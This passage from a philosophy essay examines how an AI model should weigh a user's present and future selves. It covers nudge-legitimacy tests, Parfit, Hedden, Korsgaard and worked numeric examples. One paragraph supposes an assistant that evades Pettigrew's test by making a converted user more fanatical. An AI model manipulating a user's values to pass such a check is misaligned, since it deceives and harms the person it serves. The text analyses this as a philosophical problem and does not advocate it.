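On Bykvist's view, the assistant should leave Charlie alone, because a life he rates at −1 is better for him than one he rates at −5. This seems right unless the extra water does him some good that his scores leave out. Carroll and colleagues say the policy is hard to assess. A rule could require both tests, allowing influence only if every reachable self approves and the resulting self rates its life at least as highly as the original would have. That would protect Charlie, but the assistant would again need a common zero to apply the rule, and would be allowed to do even less than before.

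### Tests for nudges

Governments face a version of the assistant's problem when they try to influence citizens without forcing them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call an intervention a *nudge* if it changes how people see their options without removing any or making them much harder to choose, as when a cafeteria lists its healthier dishes first. A nudge passes their test for legitimacy if the person would afterwards judge themselves better off for it, given all the relevant evidence, time to reflect and no errors of reasoning. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) explains a problem that L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised with this test in 2019. If the nudge changes a person's values, the person may approve of it only because it worked, as converted Bob would approve of his conversion.

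The obvious fix is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew tests this idea on two people deciding whether to adopt a child, who would keep their present values if they didn't adopt.

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First person, now | 12 | 8 |
| First person, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second person, now | 120 | 128 |
| Second person, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

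The first person doesn't want to adopt now, so a test that requires approval at both times forbids the nudge. The second person wants to adopt now and would still prefer being a parent afterwards, so the same test allows it. But adopting would take the second person from a life they rate at 120 to one they rate at 12. Pettigrew, following Bykvist, thinks it would be better to stay child-free and live with a slight regret.

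He therefore keeps the requirement of approval at both times but applies it to the person's global utilities, the weighted averages he thinks people should use for decisions. Suppose the present self gives itself three quarters of the weight. For the first person, adopting has a value of

$$\tfrac34(8)+\tfrac14(128)=38,$$

compared with 12 for staying child-free. For the second person, adopting has a value of $\tfrac34(128)+\tfrac14(12)=99$, compared with 120. If the self after adoption also gives itself three quarters of the weight, the values of adopting become 98 and 41, which leaves both verdicts the same. So Pettigrew's test allows the government to nudge the first person and forbids it to nudge the second.

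| Test | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after the nudge | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approval before and after, by each self's own preferences | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Unambiguous desirability | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Approval before and after, by weighted averages | Allowed | Forbidden |

Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test, though they note that he uses global utilities. The tests differ more than this suggests, since they give different results for both people.

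Pettigrew's verdict on the second person is convincing, but his verdict on the first is much less so. He introduced this example as one in which a nudge seems illegitimate, because the government would be pushing someone towards a life they don't want, knowing that it would change what they want. Yet his own test permits the nudge, and would still permit it if the present self gave the future parent anything more than a thirtieth of the weight, because the parent's 128 is large enough to outweigh almost any objection.

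An assistant could use this to get around the test. If original Bob gives himself three quarters of the weight, ten steps of conspiracies are worth −500 to him, against 100 for doing nothing, so the test forbids his conversion. But if the assistant could make converted Bob ten times as enthusiastic, the value would rise to 1,750 and the test would allow it. A more fanatical new self would therefore be easier to justify creating. Pettigrew's suggestion of giving less weight to selves with very different values might prevent this.

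The nudger also has to find out what weights the person uses, and many people have never set any. In that case, Pettigrew thinks a nudge is acceptable only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favoured it, both before and after the nudge. He also considers a familiar liberal standard that is easier to meet, under which people need only endorse their values when they reflect on how they acquired them. The new parent would endorse the result of the nudge, so this standard doesn't rule it out. Pettigrew rejects such nudges because they let a government shape its citizens' values, as party propaganda in schools would. He suggests that the objection may extend to any actor with great power over a person's life. That would probably include a company whose assistant advises millions of people every day.

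People can also disagree about what counts as an error of reasoning. Suppose an employee pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. Whether the employee would approve on reflection depends on whether reflection removes their tendency to discount the future heavily, and theorists disagree about whether heavy discounting is irrational. Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always accept the person's own view of what is rational, but an assistant that did so would leave many people with small pensions.

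### Parents who can see what is coming

A parent often knows better than a child how the child's preferences will change. Heifetz and colleagues ask when such a parent may intervene, using "parent" to include governments. Their parent can bind the child to a plan, has a view about how to combine the wishes of the child's selves, and prefers to make only changes that every self welcomes.

If the child is a sophisticated chooser, such changes are almost always available. Heifetz and colleagues prove that for nearly all combinations of preferences, the plan the child would follow alone is not Pareto efficient, unless some of the child's choices are already at the limit of what is possible. Stable preferences are one of the rare exceptions, because the child's selves then have no conflict.

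In their example, a child has three days to finish a chore of size 3, and doing an amount $x$ in one day takes $x^2$ hours. Each day's self counts past and present hours in full and future hours at half. The table gives each self's weighted total of hours under three plans.

| Plan | Amount on days 1, 2 and 3 | Cost to self 1 | Cost to self 2 | Cost to self 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child alone | 0.65, 0.78, 1.57 | 1.96 | 2.26 | 3.49 |
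| Parent's first choice | 0.81, 0.97, 1.22 | 1.87 | 2.34 | 3.08 |
| Best plan that no self opposes | 0.78, 0.83, 1.39 | 1.92 | 2.26 | 3.23 |

The parent weights the three selves equally and would prefer to spread the work more evenly, but this would make the second self worse off. Under the last plan, the first self works harder because it knows that the second self will too, and the second self is exactly as well off as before. The parent accepts a slightly smaller total benefit to avoid overruling any of the selves.

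The result changes if the child is naive, meaning that the first self believes it will stop putting work off from tomorrow. It does 0.6 of the chore on the first day and expects to do 1.2 on each of the others. But it will do 0.8 on the second day and be left with 1.6 on the third. Heifetz and colleagues judge how well off the first self is by what it expects, and it already expects its favourite plan. Any intervention therefore makes it worse off in its own eyes, so no Pareto improvement exists. Telling the child the truth doesn't help, because the first self becomes more pessimistic and feels worse. In their example, this holds even if the child already thinks the bad outcome is as likely as not.

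They suggest that the parent could then choose the plan that minimises the largest disappointment to any self. Here the parent would have the child do about 0.67, 0.98 and 1.35 on the three days. The first two selves would each be about 0.04 worse off than they expected, and the third would be about 0.33 better off. The selves' utilities must share a unit because this rule compares the sizes of their disappointments.

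The first self's veto comes entirely from its mistaken forecast. A parent who judged by what would really happen would find amounts of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.5 better for all three selves than 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6, because the costs fall from 1.96, 2.28 and 3.56 to about 1.94, 2.26 and 3.38. Unambiguous desirability would allow this intervention, because Carroll and colleagues compare a policy with the actual results of doing nothing.

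The choice between these two baselines matters a good deal for Alice's assistant because most people in the experiments were closer to naive than sophisticated. If Alice is certain that she will keep to her diet, an assistant that let her expectations rule out restrictions could never restrict her later choices, however often she had lapsed before. An assistant that used its own forecast could help her, but she would have to accept restrictions that she saw no need for.

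## Whether time-slices can be treated as separate parties

An assistant that restricts Alice today for the sake of Alice next month treats her present and future selves as two clients with competing claims. If she is one person who sometimes changes her mind, it is less clear that her future self needs protection from her present one.

### Identity, and rationality at a moment

Parfit provided the main philosophical support for comparing a person's successive selves to separate people. He argued that being the same person over time consists entirely in other facts, such as links of memory and character. In one argument, he imagined a range of operations, from one in which surgeons replace a few of a patient's cells with copies of Greta Garbo's to one in which they replace them all. The patient survives the first operation but not the last, yet no single cell seems to make the difference.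 Parfit thought that for some operations in between, the question of whether the patient survives has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that will happen.

If he is right, only the links between Aneri and the future police officer, and not the bare fact that they are one person, can justify treating their conflict differently from a conflict between two people. But these links come in degrees, so they don't divide a life into a definite number of parties. Parfit compared talk of successive selves to the way historians divide a nation's past into periods.

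In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden draws a sharper division by asking what people ought to believe. He describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while physicists who disagree with one another at a conference do not. Hedden thinks this is only because the physicists have different evidence. In his view, when we judge rationality, the relation between two moments in one person's life is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He holds that what you ought to think now doesn't depend directly on what you thought before, and that you should treat your past and future opinions like anyone else's.

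In Hedden's main argument, a teletransporter in New York scans a woman and vaporises her, and exact duplicates appear in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same woman. But if we know what evidence the Los Angeles duplicate has, we can work out what she ought to believe without settling that question. He concludes that what rationality requires doesn't depend on who is identical to whom.

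This is harder to apply to preferences. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's later book, Lenman (2017) reports that Hedden thinks only one set of ultimate preferences (rankings of completely specified worlds) is rational. Fully rational selves would then never disagree about how their life should go. Hedden treats Fernando's two selves as being as separate as two people, but he also implies that if they rank complete worlds differently, at least one of them is mistaken. That gives little support to a rule for splitting the difference.

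Lenman also discusses a version of the Russian nobleman who gives to liberal causes in his youth and conservative ones in old age, so that his donations cancel out. Hedden replies that rational requirements don't apply to sequences of actions, and that stable intentions, like a good memory, are useful but not rationally required. Lenman thinks it is reasonable to focus on moments when assessing belief, which aims at truth, but much less reasonable when assessing action, because people act for ends that take time. Aristotle's flourishing, for example, is a settled condition that nobody has for just a moment. Podgorski (2016) accepts that people should treat their own attitudes at other times like other people's attitudes, but argues that this leaves room for norms about how attitudes develop.

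### The person who has to act

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, replied to Parfit in 1989 that people need to be unified in order to act, whatever the truth about identity. You have one body and can do only one thing with it at a time, so you have to settle conflicts among your motives. Most actions also take time. To start police training, Aneri has to think of the person who will finish it as herself, which already means treating that person as more than another party with interests.

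This is a good reason for a person to settle their conflicts, but it doesn't determine how. Fernando can identify fully with his retired self and still disagree with him about the money. Like Korsgaard, Pettigrew wants a single decision, and he describes himself as a corporate entity made up of his selves. They disagree about what unifies the selves. Korsgaard thinks people unify themselves by committing to plans and principles, whereas Pettigrew averages the selves' values. An assistant could calculate that average for Alice, but it could not make a commitment, in Korsgaard's sense, on her behalf.

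The philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in the 1990s that people make themselves into persons by understanding their experiences as parts of a continuing story, which must roughly fit the facts. Without that story, a time-slice's preferences would be much harder to understand. Blandine's wish to join a band, for example, made sense because she had spent years practising. In a 2014 book, Schechtman put more weight on how other people help unify a person's life, including the lives of infants and people with dementia, who cannot tell their own stories. But stories don't settle conflicts of values either, since the nobleman's story could present his later conservatism as a betrayal of his youth or as a sign that he had grown up.

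In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against combining the preferences of a person's time-slices, citing Korsgaard and Schechtman. They object that doing so raises difficult questions about how to weight those preferences and ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. They propose that developers instead train general-purpose assistants to meet an ideal of good assistance. Such an assistant puts people's values ahead of their immediate requests when the two conflict. It lets those values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, but does not manipulate them. When someone faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps them make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best.

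This works well if Alice still values her health and merely has a craving. If her values have changed, respecting them could mean following either the old ones or the new ones. The assistant could remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether it still stands, which treats her as a person with a history. But that lets her present self decide, which the instruction was meant to prevent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a complete standard, and think society has to decide collectively what good assistance involves.

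### How selves differ from members of a group

Even if the comparison is sound, selves lack several abilities that members of a group have.

A person's successive selves never meet, so they cannot bargain. Theories of bargaining use what each of two people would get if talks failed to predict how they will divide a gain, but selves hold no talks. Because selves cannot bargain, foreseeable waste can persist within a life. The three selves who end up spending 60, 40 and 20 would all prefer 55, 40 and 25. Three people in their position could sign a contract to spend those amounts, but the selves depend on the first one to bind the others, if it can. An adviser who picks a compromise for them is making the choice, because the selves have not agreed to it.

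Influence also runs only forward. Two people in a repeated game can each punish the other, but a later self can hurt an earlier one only by spoiling a future that the earlier one cared about. In the example of the fruit tree, each self waits for ripe fruit because a lapse would make all its successors stop waiting. With δ at 0.9, this threat works only if

$$0.9\beta+8.1\beta\ge 0.5+4.5\beta,$$

which means that β must be at least 1/9. The left side is the value of today's fruit and all later fruit if everyone waits, and the right side is their value if everyone eats unripe fruit. A self that cared less than this about the future would eat today's fruit whatever its successors threatened.

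Later selves generally cannot compensate earlier ones, so a change can pass the compensation test even when no compensation is possible. The debts to past selves that Pettigrew describes have the same problem. Blandine can honour her younger self's love of music, but that self will never learn of it or enjoy the result.

### Counting one self as ten

Nobody can say how many selves a life contains, whereas a committee has a definite number of members. Posner (1997) describes the characters in Edward Albee's play *Three Tall Women*, aged 26, 52 and 92, as three selves of one person in *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, but Albee could equally have divided her life into ten. Hedden argues in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* that even at a single time there may be far more agents than we suppose.

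Suppose we can count Fernando's retirement as one self or as ten selves with the same preferences. As before, his present self scores charity at 10 and his children at 4, while each retired self scores charity at 3 and his children at 8.

| Rule | One retired self | Ten retired selves |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto criterion | No ranking | No ranking |
| Majority vote | Tie | Children, 10 votes to 1 |
| Average, same weight for every self | Charity, 6.5 to 6 | Children, 7.6 to 3.6 |
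| Average, half as much weight for each retired self | Charity, 7.7 to 5.3 | Children, 7.3 to 4.2 |
| Average, half of all the weight for retirement | Charity, 6.5 to 6 | Charity, 6.5 to 6 |
| Smallest maximum loss to any self | Charity, 5 against 6 | Charity, 5 against 6 |

Giving less weight to selves with different values, as in the fourth row, doesn't prevent the reversal, because ten small weights can add up to a large one. Pettigrew's requirement that the weights add up to 1 doesn't prevent it either, because it fixes only their total. The fifth row avoids the problem by giving retirement a share of the weight and dividing that share among however many selves it contains. Weighting each self by how long it lasts would also work. So "equal weight for every self" is incomplete until someone specifies how long a self lasts, just as it was without a common unit of utility.

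Whether splitting one self into several changes a sum depends on what each self scores. The real-time sum and the long-run criterion add up what happens in each period, so cutting a period into ten parts makes no difference if each part gets a tenth of the score. But if every self scores the whole life, splitting one self into ten counts that score ten times. Splitting can also change the verdicts of rules that average over selves or subtract an amount for each. Suppose a stretch of life is worth 20 in total. If we subtract a critical level of 3 per self, the stretch contributes 17 when counted as one self, but −10 when counted as ten selves worth 2 each. The average per self falls from 20 to 2.

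Under unanimity rules such as the Pareto criterion and unambiguous desirability, dividing a person into more selves is sure to leave the results unchanged only if each added self has the same preferences as an existing one. If we divide Alice's day finely enough to find a self who exists only during her craving at seven in the evening, that self gets a veto too. Finer divisions therefore tend to reduce the number of options the Pareto criterion can rank.

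With present bias, the length of a self also affects what people will do. For example, someone with a β of 1/2 might have to choose on 1 April between seven hours of unpleasant work that day and eight on 15 April. If the present lasts a day, they count the later work as four hours and put it off. If the present lasts all month, β applies to neither date and they do the work at once. Researchers can test such predictions against behaviour, but they could not determine by experiment how many votes a retired self should have.

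### One person with one set of values

The problems of weighting and counting would disappear if a person had the same values throughout life. One way to get this result is Stigler and Becker's model of stable tastes, which attributes apparent changes to circumstances. Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, points out that the model helps economists judge people's welfare only if people foresee how their choices will affect their later preferences. The experiments on prediction suggest that people often fail to foresee this.

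Pettigrew also objects that scoring each moment separately leaves out long projects. He describes Chinara, who wants to have written a novel. She gets no satisfaction from a half-written one, and she knows she will stop caring about the book once it is finished.

Suppose the novel takes ten months to write, and she could instead watch television, which she would score at 1 a month. Writing gives her nothing she wants at the time, either during those months or when the book is finished, so it scores 0 and television scores 10. Yet it seems reasonable for her to write the novel, since each month of work brings her closer to what she wants most during that month. This example also counts against the real-time sum and supports Lenman's point about ends that take time.

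A defender could let Chinara score her whole life at each moment. If having written the book is worth 10 to each of her ten writing selves, writing now scores 100. But this is Pettigrew's own theory with equal weights, so he doesn't object to it. This version also brings back the question of how many selves to count.

Someone might instead look for unity in the values people want to have. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value frivolity a little more. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed roughly that such higher-order preferences should decide. Pettigrew objects that they may change along with the ordinary ones, as when a new parent comes to value parenthood and to approve of valuing it. He also sees no reason why they should always prevail, since Giang could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish to value frivolity more. David Strohmaier,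 reviewing Pettigrew's book, takes these objections seriously but suggests that higher-order preferences deserve more than three pages, especially since Pettigrew returns to them later.

The other rival holds that there is one correct utility function and that people's values are their best estimates of it. Pettigrew credits Ralph Wedgwood with a view of this kind. If $P(v)$ is how likely a person thinks it is that $v$ is the correct function, their utility for an outcome $o$ is

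$$U(o)=\sum_v P(v)\,v(o).$$

Pettigrew imagines Effie, who is 20 and thinking of joining the army. She considers it equally likely that the correct value of being a soldier is 9 or 1, so she scores it at 5, the same as civilian life. By 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one value or the other, and so will score soldiering at 8.2 or 1.8. She thinks these later scores equally likely, and they average 5, so her present score already takes them into account.

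On this view, a person's later values are evidence, and their influence on a decision should depend on how reliable they are. Pettigrew illustrates this with an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. You are one of ten people who assess claims. Each time, nine of you agree and are right, and each person is the odd one out a tenth of the time. If you think a claim is true, you should be 90 per cent confident. If you then ask one of the others at random and they disagree, you should drop to 50 per cent, and if they agree, you should be certain. Future selves could provide evidence in the same way, so nobody would have to decide what weight they deserve out of fairness.

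Pettigrew rejects the view because it requires too many objective facts. Most people would agree that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but a correct answer to whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and by exactly how much, is much less plausible.

Hedden's position on ultimate preferences is at least as demanding. He reasons that the basic moral facts are knowable without experience and that ideally rational people would be certain of them. Lenman thinks this argument is far too quick and adds that real people have no preferences between completely specified worlds. Burri's *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* suggests the more moderate option of giving extra weight to morally better preferences. This requires only that some values be better than others. It would help with Fernando's choice between charity and portraits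 but probably not with Aneri's choice of career.

Some changes of value also look like learning. A novelist may say that finishing a book taught them it wasn't worth writing. If Alice describes her change of mind this way, the assistant can ask what she learned, even if there is no single correct scale of values.

### Selves as a manner of speaking

Several writers who popularized the idea of multiple selves did not mean it literally. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who hide their cigarettes or put the alarm clock out of reach as if two selves took turns in command, but he meant this mainly as a way of describing behaviour. In his introduction to *The Multiple Self*, a book he edited in the 1980s, Elster warned that, apart from pathological cases, there is just one person, who has to sort out their own conflicts.

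The predictions don't depend on time-slices literally being separate parties. The accounts of naive, sophisticated and committed planning, including intrapersonal equilibrium, all describe what a person will choose at various dates. Averaging a patient ranking with an impatient one produces preference reversals as a matter of arithmetic, no matter who or what has the rankings.

The Pareto criterion can still be used in a different form. Hédoin describes work by Bernheim and Rangel that starts from a person's choices under various conditions, such as different dates or different ways of presenting the options. One option is clearly better for the person than another if, under every condition, they would choose the first and never the second whenever the first is available. Economists can call each condition a self, but agreement among selves then means that a preference is robust and no longer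 represents consent. Like the ordinary criterion, this one leaves many pairs of options unranked.

The moral claims depend more on time-slices being separate parties, because a debt to one's past self requires a creditor and a complaint about unfair weights requires someone to make it. Someone who thinks the slices are literally separate parties can say that Fernando's retired self deserves equal weight. Otherwise, equal weights are one way for Fernando to decide, and he needs another reason to choose them.

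Hédoin adds that autonomy belongs to persons, so a theory based only on the welfare of selves cannot account for it. He thinks liberals can justify paternalism only if reasonable people could consent to a rule that sometimes overrides their preferences. On this account, Alice's instruction about fast food is a rule she made for herself, and she might still have the authority to repeal it. The assistant would have to judge whether she was thinking clearly when she made the rule and whether she is now.
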